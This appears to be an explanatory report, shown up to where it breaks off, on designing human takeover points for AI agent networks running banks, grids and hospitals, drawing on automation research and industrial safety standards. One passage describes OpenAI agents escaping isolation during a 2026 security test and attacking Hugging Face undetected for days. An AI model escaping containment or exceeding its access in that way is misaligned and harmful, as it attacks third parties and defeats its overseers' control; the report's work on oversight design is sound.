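# Designing human takeover points for AI agent networks running essential services

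## What is a takeover point, and why do agent networks need them?

A takeover point is a designed place and moment at which a person can pause, override or roll back AI agents, with something else ready to run the service. The idea is older than AI. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, and a chemical plant operator can switch a valve from automatic to manual control. Banks, electricity grids and hospitals need takeover points because they are beginning to hand work to AI agents, sometimes several that act on one another's results. All three are essential services, meaning that an interruption quickly harms people, and switching off a faulty agent may cause an interruption.

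### Agents, networks and orchestrators

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools or equipment. It is usually built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Text alone can't move money or open a circuit breaker, so an ordinary program reads the model's output and carries out its requests. When the output contains a request in an agreed format, such as a transfer of £50,000, the program calls the bank's payment software and returns the result to the model as more text. The model produces its next request, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. FERC's *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a set of slides from the US energy regulator's website, describes this loop for studies of grid expansion, in which the agent plans, calls tools, reads the results and tries again, while existing power-system simulators do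 the mathematics.

A model's output becomes an action only when a program executes it. That program can refuse, delay or record a request regardless of what the model produces, so it is one of several places where a stop can take effect.

An agent network consists of several agents that exchange messages, share data or act on each other's results. An orchestrator is the program that assigns work to them and passes their requests to tools. A network can fail even when every agent works as intended. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades among the faults that arise between agents. Testing agents one at a time will not reveal these faults.

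An invented bank, for example, uses three agents to handle outgoing payments. The screening agent checks payments for fraud and against sanctions lists, and marks those that pass as cleared. The liquidity agent moves funds between the bank's accounts so that there is money to cover the cleared payments. The release agent sends 20 cleared payments a minute, averaging £50,000 each, for a total of £1 million a minute. It relies on the mark in the record and repeats none of the screening.

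### What a person can do at a takeover point

*Pausing* agents stops them from taking new actions but keeps their state, so that work can resume. In an *override*, a person's command replaces the agent's and the service keeps running, as when a staff member holds back one suspicious payment or sends an urgent one by hand. *Rollback* returns records or equipment to an earlier state, as far as possible. The bank can change a mark from "cleared" back to "unchecked", but it cannot retrieve money from another bank by editing its own records. For that, it has to attempt a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund. *In-flight actions*, which the agent has issued but which have not yet completed when the stop arrives, fall between actions that can be rolled back and those that need a compensating action.

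In the meantime, a *fallback* must run the service. It may be simpler automation or people. The invented bank might use a program with fixed rules to release payments to recipients it has paid before, and leave the rest to staff. The fallback should bring the service to a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without growing harm. Some states are safe only for a limited time. Holding a queue of payments for ten minutes probably hurts nobody, but holding it overnight means missed wages and failed house purchases. On a grid, where supply has to match demand from moment to moment, ceasing to act may not be a safe state at all.

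*Resumption*, the return of work to the agents, needs as much design as the stop. A paused agent keeps its state while conditions change, so a liquidity agent restarted with balances from forty minutes ago would move funds based on wrong figures. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running systems, Perez (2026) finds that current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect structured reopening. Perez gives an example involving whole models: Anthropic withdrew two in June 2026 after a US government directive, then restored access in stages after training a filter against the security bypass that the government had cited.

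People often confuse takeover points with approval gates. An *approval gate* is a step, chosen in advance by the designers, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. At a takeover point, a person intervenes on their own initiative, possibly at a moment nobody foresaw and with actions already under way, and the agents carry on if the person does nothing. Gates are common in agent software. Bengio and colleagues describe one framework, LangChain's, in which a reviewer can approve, edit or reject each tool call. They also report that Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people who see many prompts begin to approve them without looking. In the invented bank, a gate on every payment would leave a single reviewer three seconds for each. A bank could sensibly gate the large and unusual payments, but for the rest it would depend on being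 able to step in.

### Interruption is less than takeover

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines the screens and controls of 22 agent systems and distinguishes two mechanisms that are often both called "human control". Interruption lets the user pause or stop the agent. Takeover lets the user assume control of the task environment or of particular steps in the agent's work. For example, users of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, can take over the browser. A button that halts the release agent lets the bank interrupt it. To take over, the bank's staff also need the queue on a screen, the authority to send payments and a working route to the payment system.

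Feng and colleagues add that either mechanism depends on how the system treats actions in progress or just completed. The system might abort at once or finish the current step, and it needs a procedure for rollback and follow-up. Aborting halfway through a transfer can leave one account debited and the other not yet credited, while finishing the step may complete a fraud. The study catalogued the designs of the 22 publicly available interactive systems but did not measure whether people could use them under pressure. The distinction between the two mechanisms also applies in a control room, but the study offers no evidence that operators there would use either one successfully.

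The Singapore Consensus covers the same subject under its eighth principle, interruptibility. Bengio and colleagues define an agent as interruptible if its operators can at any time safely halt it, temporarily or permanently, redirect it and undo its actions, and if it cannot interfere with the controls they use. They advise developers to put those controls outside the agent's own reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system, and to use a graduated response that runs from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which they cite, has a similar "containment ladder" that starts by limiting the rate of tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and reserves an irreversible kill switch for critical cases.

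In the bank, throttling the release agent from 20 payments a minute to two would cut the outflow to £100,000 a minute and give staff some time. Isolating the agent would disconnect it from the payment network and leave its queue intact. Terminating it might destroy its working state, including its record of which payments were half finished, unless another program had kept a log.

The principle has two weaknesses as a guide for essential services. It guarantees reversal "at any point", although the same passage says that some actions are irreversible. Its steps also only restrain the agent, so a bank could follow every step correctly and still have nobody sending the wages.

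### What agents do today

The invented bank gives its agents more freedom than documented banks do. BNY, a New York bank that handles $2.5 trillion in transactions a day, has nearly 140 "digital employees", each built from several agents, according to Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*. One of them repairs addresses on cross-border payments. It reads the address, uses a mapping service to work out, for example, which York the sender meant, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. A check that used to take five or six minutes now takes under 30 seconds. Microsoft supplies the bank and has an interest in presenting the work favorably, but PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) also reports that BNY and DBS, a Singapore bank, use agents for back-office work within limits. Banks are even stricter with their customers'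 agents. Large US banks let these outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own, as PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October.

Much of the wider activity consists of trials. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of the financial firms surveyed were adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% at more mature stages. The 52% figure overstates adoption at ordinary banks, because the sample contained more financial technology start-ups and similar firms than traditional institutions, and adoption was higher among the former (57% against 45%). It also doesn't measure how much authority the agents have. The closest example to the liquidity agent is an experiment published by the Bank of Canada, *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (2025), which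 tested a ChatGPT model on simulated payment scenarios. The paper reports that the model kept precautionary reserves and ranked urgent payments sensibly, but the model only made recommendations and no real money moved.

The clearest example of an agent network on the grid comes from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Power companies send it more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or lines out of service. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro describes agents that share context through a common orchestrator. One writes a nightly analysis of the requests, another answers questions about operating procedures, and a third monitors critical outages. The nightly analysis covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Human reviewers keep final authority, as Abdul-Rahman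 and Gopinathan promised on CAISO's behalf during the pilot, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*.

The claim that the system is in live use rests on the account of Khuhro, an executive of the company that sells it. Khuhro lists a display of spare generating capacity among the live features, but CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026), a presentation from May, mentions an AI tool for monitoring next-day capacity that was still in testing. These may be the same product at different dates. GridMind, Argonne National Laboratory's multi-agent assistant for grid operators, is a research system.

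In *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation*, Wang (2026) reports for the state news agency Xinhua that an AI platform launched in July handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. This may go further than anything in the Californian account, because dispatch means setting how much each plant produces, which is closer to control. However, Wang does not call the platform an agent network or say whether a person approves its dispatch instructions.

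A familiar use of AI in hospitals is drafting clinical notes. Software turns a recorded consultation into text, which the doctor corrects and signs. The signature is an approval gate, and the software alone is not an agent network. It would become part of one if the note triggered drug orders, pharmacy checks and bed assignments that other agents carried out with no person in between.

### Why a stop button is not enough

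Perez begins with the simplest kind of stop, the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, and doing so is usually safe, but an unwarranted stop can injure riders. The opposite failure occurred at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when passengers walked past a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes. An employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

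Stopping an essential service does more harm, and the harm grows with time. If the bank halts all three agents and has no fallback, after an hour it will have failed to send 1,200 payments worth £60 million, nearly all of them legitimate. EU law requires high-risk AI systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez observes that it rarely specifies what that state would be.

A narrower stop runs into the other difficulty, which is specific to networks, because the agents still running can continue to do harm. Suppose that at 10:00 the screening agent receives an incomplete sanctions list and starts to clear payments that it should hold. It clears 20 a minute, and about 100 cleared payments normally wait in the release queue. At 10:12 someone notices and pauses the screening agent. By then it has cleared 240 payments using the incomplete list. The release agent has sent 140 of them,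 worth £7 million. The other 100 are in the queue, marked as cleared like any others, and the release agent will send them all in the next five minutes. Pausing the release agent as well would keep that £5 million in the bank, but the liquidity agent would keep moving funds to cover payments that are no longer leaving, and might drain accounts that other departments need.

At 10:12, staff would want to intervene more selectively. They would hold the 100 queued payments and check them again, ask other banks to return any of the 140 that prove improper, undo the transfers that no longer serve a purpose, and send new payments through a simpler screening program. To do this, they need a record of which clearances relied on the faulty list and which later actions relied on those clearances. Without it, they can only stop too much or too little. Such records may be scarce. An expert quoted in *Utilities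 turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most electricity utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

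## What goes wrong when people take over from automation?

Until 10:12, the staff of the invented bank did little except watch agents that nearly always worked. Then, within minutes, they had to work out what had happened, choose what to stop and run part of the service themselves. Researchers have studied people in this position for decades, mostly in cockpits and industrial control rooms and more recently in cars. People often take control well before they understand the situation, and the design of the automation can lengthen that delay in understanding.

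### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants. It describes designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to do without one. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may have lost this skill and struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own correction. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

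Knowledge fades too. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. The same could happen at a bank, where the first supervisors of a screening agent will have screened payments themselves but their successors may never have. Hospitals face a similar loss of clinical skill.

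Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to understand what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used this time to build up predictions and decisions that would matter later, which they couldn't get from a glance at the instruments. An operator who has to act immediately has no time to do this.

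Bainbridge considered monitoring automation partly impossible. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Alarms can alert people to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail. If a computer was chosen because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and if the computer was brought in because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear what standard the person should use.

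Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves operators with a task that only someone already in active control could perform. The most successful systems may therefore need the most operator training, because their operators step in least often.

The paper supports this reasoning with examples and earlier experiments but does not measure how often takeovers fail. Bainbridge also noted that where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant can shut itself down and nobody has to take over. The ironies matter most where the process has to keep going, as with an aircraft in flight or a bank's payments.

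### Automation surprises

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot easily explain. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation in the 1980s, found that pilots most often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next.

Many surprises involve modes. The flight management system, a computer that guides an airliner along its route, follows different rules in different modes. A pilot makes a *mode error* by taking an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. The system also changes modes without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude or nears an unsafe speed. A pilot who set it up correctly can therefore be wrong about its mode a minute later.

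Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how well pilots kept track of what the automation was doing. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737 trainer. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits, and six were finishing their conversion training. The researchers built the flight around problems that other pilots had reported, and questioned the participants during quiet stretches.

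Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than fourteen did on several unusual tasks. Asked how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, sixteen pilots described pulling back the throttles and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which at that speed would have pushed the throttles forward again. The other four answered correctly, though one did not know why the answer was right. Seven pilots knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's signals, although they might need to do so to avoid another aircraft. When the researchers cut the signal that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the main display, which marked the failure only by removing symbols.

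The pilots were a small group of volunteers, and several results came from their answers rather than their actions, so the exact proportions may not hold in ordinary flying. Still, these pilots could operate the system well on a normal day. Their gaps appeared only in the rare situations where they would have had to take over, so good everyday performance is poor evidence that an operator is ready to do so.

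Other evidence also points to the displays. When the mode changes, a green box appears briefly around the new mode's name, yet Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) indicated that 30–40% of these changes go undetected. Interruptions add to the problem. In a survey of 276 pilots at a US airline, published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010), only 20% estimated that they deliberately checked the automation's mode nearly every time after an interruption, such as a problem in the cabin, and 38% estimated that they did so less than half the time.

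A later simulator study, *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), found that pilots completed the flight successfully but rarely diagnosed the disturbances they met, because they lacked knowledge and time. Poor feedback also delayed detection, which let the disturbances grow. Recovery without diagnosis may be good enough in an aircraft, where regaining the intended path removes the immediate danger, but it is riskier in an agent network. If staff recall one bad payment without finding the incomplete sanctions list that caused it, they will face another a few seconds later.

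### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the flight computers disengaged the autopilot because the speed readings no longer agreed.

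The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but the copilot kept pulling the nose up. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

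The autopilot disconnected because its data were unreliable, so the pilots took over with the same unreliable data. They were in turbulence and near the aircraft's altitude limit, where there was little margin for a clumsy correction. This is an extreme case of Bainbridge's point that the conditions automation can't handle are often hard for people too.

The cockpit's design made matters worse. Its messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust, but none named the airspeed fault that caused them. Guidance bars on the main display vanished and reappeared on their own, at times indicating a nose-up input. The stall warning depended on the measured airspeed, and when that fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data and the warning stopped, even though the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became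 valid and the warning started again.

The captain had full authority but almost no context when he walked in 97 seconds after the disconnection. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. The BEA judged that he would have had to question them about the sequence of events to make a diagnosis, and that the situation was too urgent for that.

Besides the design, the BEA blamed the pilots' control inputs and their lack of training in manual flying at high altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the BEA's view that startle and emotional shock explain the violent first inputs. Earlier crews had met the same failure without straying far from their flight path, so this handover was survivable. But the aircraft left its safe flying range within a minute of the disconnection, before the captain had reached the cockpit. A single accident doesn't show how often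 such handovers fail.

### Out of the loop

Psychologists call people *out of the loop* when they have lost track of the state of a task that automation has been doing for them. Endsley and Kiris (1995) produced this effect in an experiment where an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules, helped people with a navigation task. When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much control they had kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to a shift from active to passive processing, because people who only receive a result do less with the information than people who have to produce it.

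Experiments of this kind are small, and they disagree. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for example, Endsley and Kaber tested 30 people in simulations with several levels of automation and occasional failures, and found a more complicated pattern. Linda Onnasch and colleagues therefore combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis in 2014. They divided the work into four stages, which were gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They ranked a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or reached a later stage. For each experiment, they calculated how closely performance followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1.

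| Outcome as automation increases | Overall correlation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better results in normal operation and worse results after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. Worse results after a failure seemed most likely once automation moved from analyzing information to choosing actions. Agents that clear payments or dispatch power plants choose actions, whereas software that only summarizes outage requests does not.

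The evidence for the harms is weaker than the evidence for the benefits. The two negative results barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a test that looked for an effect in only one direction. Results also varied widely between experiments. The correlation for situational awareness was −1 in one and about 0.6 in another.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) is the sharpest challenge to the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning had expert operators perform realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find it. In a separate reply to another critic, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks cannot predict what happens in a control room. Balfe and colleagues also studied a complex control environment in *Impact of Automation*.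 They found that more automation reduced participants' reported workload, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation.

Several researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, its measures and its results were not suited to testing the effect. The dispute is still open and is partly about what counts as a failure. An expert crew may cope well when one automated function drops out and the rest of the control room still works, but that is little evidence of how people would cope if they had to resume the whole task. A bank or grid operator can treat the lumberjack effect as a serious possibility to test with its own staff. Preparing for an effect that turns out to be absent would mean paying for some unnecessary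 training, but failing to prepare for a real one could cost far more.

### Hands first, understanding later

Research on automated driving distinguishes how quickly drivers respond to a takeover request from how long they then need to drive acceptably. Some automated cars let drivers do other things as long as they can take over when alerted. TinyFish, a company that sells AI agents, describes a simulator study of 79 people in which drivers distracted by reading or a video took hold of the wheel as quickly as those who had watched the road. The distracted drivers then strayed 8 to 9 centimeters further from the center of the lane. TinyFish also cites a 2026 systematic review, which found that after responding, drivers needed another two to three times their response time before their driving became acceptable.

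Drivers take hold of the wheel before they understand the situation because grasping it is a single practiced movement that requires no knowledge of the road. To understand the situation, they have to find the relevant information, work out what the car was doing and predict what will happen next, all while steering. Every correction also changes the situation they are trying to understand.

These figures should not be used to set the timing in a control room. A deviation of a few centimeters may be harmless, and lane position measures steering, so understanding can only be inferred from it. The sequence of response followed by understanding probably does carry over. Understanding may take much longer with an agent network, because the operator cannot see the problem directly as a driver can. TinyFish compares the response to clicking "approve", which shows that a person responded but not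 that they knew what they were approving. A test that stops timing when someone presses "pause" likewise measures the response but not the understanding. Industrial plants have methods for allocating time for the whole takeover.

### Stops that nobody uses

Like the passengers who walked past the escalator button, professionals also fail to use a stop that is within reach. Airlines set limits for speed, rate of descent and alignment during a landing approach. If the aircraft is outside these limits at a set height, the approach is unstable and the pilots must go around (climb away and try again). The figure usually quoted in aviation is that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

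Crews in the other 97% of cases probably continue because most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, and each one teaches them that the limits are cautious. A go-around, by contrast, is certain to use extra fuel and delay the landing immediately. A missing control cannot explain their decision, because pilots train for the go-around, have the authority to order it and can almost always carry it out. Bank staff face the same choice when they consider halting £1 million of payments a minute on a suspicion, and most of their suspicions will turn out to be wrong. They will use a stop more readily if it is narrow and easy to reverse, and if nobody punishes them for a reasonable false alarm.

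Trust in the automation also keeps people from intervening. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people don't look at readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. In the invented bank, a supervisor with the weak form never opens the sanctions list. One with the strong form opens it, sees that it is too short and assumes that the agent must have a reason. A better display might help the first supervisor but would do little for the second, who needs permission to overrule the agent and practice in doing so.

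Supervisors of AI agents may also not know that there is anything to stop. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test found a way to communicate. As Perez recounts, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face cut the intruders off but could not tell whose they were. OpenAI took another four days to discover that the agents were its own. According to TinyFish, the agents took about 17,600 actions, or one every 21 seconds, over the roughly 105 hours between first gaining full privileges on a machine outside the test environment and losing their access. Security software had detected signs of the activity but rated them as minor and alerted nobody.

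TinyFish cites a field study of 86 agent systems in production, which found that 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. That figure measures how often people get a chance to step in, but not whether they notice errors when they do.

In many cases there is no usable stop. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 left after screening. Among the agentic systems that someone could in principle have stopped, the main thing missing was the technical means, and training supervisors to act sooner would not have helped in those cases.

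### Wrong, strong and silent

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), by Sidney Dekker and David Woods, describes the most dangerous combination of traits in automation. Automation is *strong* if it can act on its own authority, and *silent* if people can't readily see what it is doing or about to do. It is *wrong* when its actions fit its model of the world but not the world itself. The invented screening agent had all three traits. It applied the sanctions list correctly, had the power to clear payments and gave no sign that the list was incomplete.

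Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high, and that sensor failed. After MCAS switched off, it could start again five seconds later, and it moved the tail surfaces more strongly than the pilots could. The pilots in the first crash did not know that MCAS existed.

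The second crash shows that a takeover point needs a workable fallback as well as a way to stop the automation. By then Boeing had issued a procedure telling pilots to cut the electric power to the part of the tail that MCAS moved, and to turn it by hand with a wheel. Cutting the power disabled MCAS, but the aircraft was diving so fast that the pilots could not turn the wheel against the force of the air on the tail. Their only remaining option was to restore the power, which also restored MCAS.

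Some engineers regard MCAS as an ordinary design error that a second sensor would have fixed. Dekker and Woods object that similar accidents keep happening in different industries, each with its own local fix. Both views can be right. Redundant sensors might well have prevented these two crashes, but designers can only add redundancy for failures they have foreseen, and people take over when something unforeseen happens. In slides from December, Woods (2025) extends the argument to AI agents, warning that their errors will have larger consequences as people give them more authority. This forecast is based on the history of older automation, not on measurements of agents.

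### What displays, alerts and handovers need

Wiener's three questions make a good specification for a supervisor's display. The display should show each agent's current task, its next action and the information behind both. It could show, beside the invented bank's queue of 100 payments, that the screening agent had cleared them with a list that loaded at 10:00 and was much shorter than the previous day's. It should mark a missing input with a visible warning, since pilots failed to notice when symbols disappeared. Important changes may also need a sound, because many pilots miss the green box.

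The main figures should not depend on the agents. Bainbridge passed on a suggestion that plants wire their most important instruments directly and leave the finer detail to the computer. The bank's equivalent is a running total of money sent, taken from the payment system, which would remain correct even if an agent's report of its own work was wrong.

Showing operators more of how automation works may not be enough. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that displays with this information helped operators when the automation controlled individual components. They did not find the same benefit when it carried out procedures, which is closer to what AI agents do. They advise caution before applying the transparency principle to such systems, so a bank should test its displays with the people who will use them.

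An alert should give the likely cause as well as the consequences, and continue for as long as the danger does. The alerts on Air France 447 did neither. An alert also has to reach a particular person who can act, or it is wasted, as happened in July 2026. Designers should not simply add more alerts, since Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators. She also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", so designers should look for automation that hides a fault by compensating for it. The liquidity agent, for example, might keep topping up the account as improper payments drained it, so that the balance looked normal until the reserves ran out. An alert on the size of the top-ups would reveal the problem earlier.

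Handover should begin before the agent can no longer handle the situation. TinyFish describes a customer-support agent that passes a case to a person when the case falls outside its routines, it cannot retrieve the data it needs or its confidence is low. The person receives the whole conversation. That may suit a single customer, but nobody has time to read the logs of three agents during an emergency. The bank's staff first need a short summary: what changed and when, which actions are under way, which will soon become irreversible and what is running the service now. The full record should also be available for anyone who needs to check it.

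The fallback then has to keep the service stable while they take this in. If nobody responds, the system needs a default that its designers chose in advance, such as holding new payments to unfamiliar recipients. Staff also need practice. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. In the bank, supervisors could screen a small share of each day's payments themselves. This would maintain their skills, and comparing their decisions with the agent's might reveal a faulty list.

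## How do industrial plants fall back safely, and how do they budget an operator's time?

Factories, refineries and nuclear power plants have long faced the problem the bank had at 10:12. Something has gone wrong, the process is still running, and stopping it the wrong way could make things worse. Their engineers therefore plan the stop, the fallback and the operator's time together, before anything fails.

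### Three ways to stop a machine

*EN 60204-1* (2018), the European edition of the IEC 60204-1 standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which differ in what happens to the power that drives the moving parts. The last column of the table is an analogy, since the standard covers only machines.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent for an agent |
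|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Cancel the agent's access to its tools immediately |
| 1 | The machine uses its power to stop in a controlled way, then power goes off | Let the agent complete or cancel its current transfer, then cancel its access |
| 2 | The machine stops in a controlled way and power stays on | Pause the agent, with its access and state intact |

A category 0 stop is the most abrupt kind, but it doesn't always bring the machine to rest soonest. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a page from a motor drive manual, warns that the motor coasts after a category 0 stop, so the machine may need separate brakes. How long it coasts depends on weight and friction. An agent that loses its access halfway through a transfer can likewise leave the work in an unintended state.

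An emergency stop must normally be category 0 or 1. The standard makes an exception where cutting the power would create new dangers. The machine may then keep its power after it stops, provided that a monitor checks that it stays stopped and safely removes the power if it doesn't. A paused agent that keeps its access needs a similar monitor to cancel that access if a new request appears.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency stop standard ISO 13850, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop overrides every other function and stays in force until a person resets it by hand. The reset permits a restart but must not cause one. If people have pressed several stop buttons, *EN 60204-1* forbids a restart until all of them are reset. An agent network could copy this rule, so that a supervisor who releases one stop doesn't unknowingly cancel a colleague's.

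ISO also requires that people be able to decide to press the button without considering the effects. This is hard for a bank to achieve because its staff have good reason to hesitate. Designers could meet the requirement by weighing the effects in advance, for example by having the button hand the queue to the fixed-rule program instead of halting all payments. The standard excludes machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, and it treats the emergency stop only as an addition to other safeguards.

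### Systems that must keep running

A metal press is safe once it stops, but a nuclear reactor needs cooling long after shutdown because its fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 7% of full power. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it moves to a safe state when it fails, and *fail-operational* if it has to keep working despite a failure. Perez similarly distinguishes an escalator, which can simply stop, from a process plant, which has to shut down in a set order.

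Plants usually choose a safe fallback for each part separately. If the control signal disappears, one spring may close the fuel valve while another opens the cooling water valve. Swapping these responses could destroy the plant. Agents also need a separate fallback for each type of action, because a bank can hold an unfamiliar payment for longer than it can hold the day's wages.

### Protection that works separately from control

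A chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures near their targets. A *safety instrumented system* has its own sensors, its own logic and often its own valves, and it acts only when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. For example, if the control system normally holds a vessel at 10 bar, the safety system might close the feed valve when the pressure reaches 15 bar, whatever the control system is commanding. Kenexis' *SIS Engineering Handbook* (2018) groups these systems with other engineered safeguards that detect an out-of-control situation and move the process to a safe state. Pressure relief systems, which need no software, are another such safeguard.

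IEC 61511 is the standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. The 61508 Association (2017), a British group that promotes such standards, explains that plants normally separate the safety system from ordinary control to reduce the chance that one fault disables both. If both relied on one pressure sensor and it stuck at 10 bar, the control system would keep feeding the vessel and the safety system would not intervene. Two separate sensors of the same make could still share a design fault. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, therefore recommends diverse technology, independent utilities such as power supplies, and physical separation.

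In the invented bank, a small program could serve as an independent safeguard by reading outgoing totals directly from the payment system and blocking transfers above a limit. A second language model checking the release agent's work would be much less independent, because if it came from the same developer and read the same records, it might accept the same incomplete sanctions list.

### Watchdogs and smooth transfers

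Some failures produce no signal instead of a dangerous reading. Engineers detect them with a *watchdog timer*, a countdown that a working program must keep resetting. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and triggers a stop or a switch to the fallback.

The rules for wireless machine controls in *EN 60204-1* apply a similar idea to the operator's link. The system has to check, continuously or at suitable intervals, whether the control can still command the machine. It also has to warn the operator as the signal weakens. If the link fails for longer than the risk assessment allows, the machine stops automatically, in some cases after moving to a predetermined state. When the link returns, the machine stays stopped until somebody deliberately restarts it.

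An agent network could follow the same rule by throttling its agents whenever the supervisor's screen loses contact with the orchestrator. But a watchdog would not have caught the faulty screening agent, because that agent kept working at its usual speed.

The handover can also cause a disturbance. Suppose a controller holds a valve 62% open in automatic mode while the manual control is still set to 40%. Switching to manual would make the valve jump to 40%. *Bumpless transfer* prevents this by making the manual control follow the automatic output, so the operator starts at 62%.

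Switching back to automatic control needs similar care. A typical controller's output is *Ke* + *I*, where *e* is the current error, *K* is a fixed multiplier and *I* is a running total built from past errors. If that total keeps growing while a person controls the valve, the valve will jump when the controller resumes. To prevent this, the controller resets *I* at the switch so that *Ke* + *I* equals the operator's last setting. For example, if the operator left the valve at 62%, with *K* = 2 and *e* = 3, the controller sets *I* to 56.

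For agents, the equivalent is an up-to-date copy of the work. The fallback program should always track the payment queue and balances, even when idle, and an agent should reload them when it resumes work.

### The Simplex architecture

A safety instrumented system usually shuts something down. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, instead keeps the system running by switching to a simpler controller that engineers can verify. Because this backup is always ready, they can use a sophisticated main controller that they cannot fully verify. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight control laws came from the older 747.

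The method has four steps:

1. Engineers define the safe states, such as the speeds and angles at which an aircraft can fly.
2. They work out the *recoverable region*, which contains every safe state from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Some safe states lie outside it. A car one meter from a wall has not crashed, but at highway speed no braking can save it.
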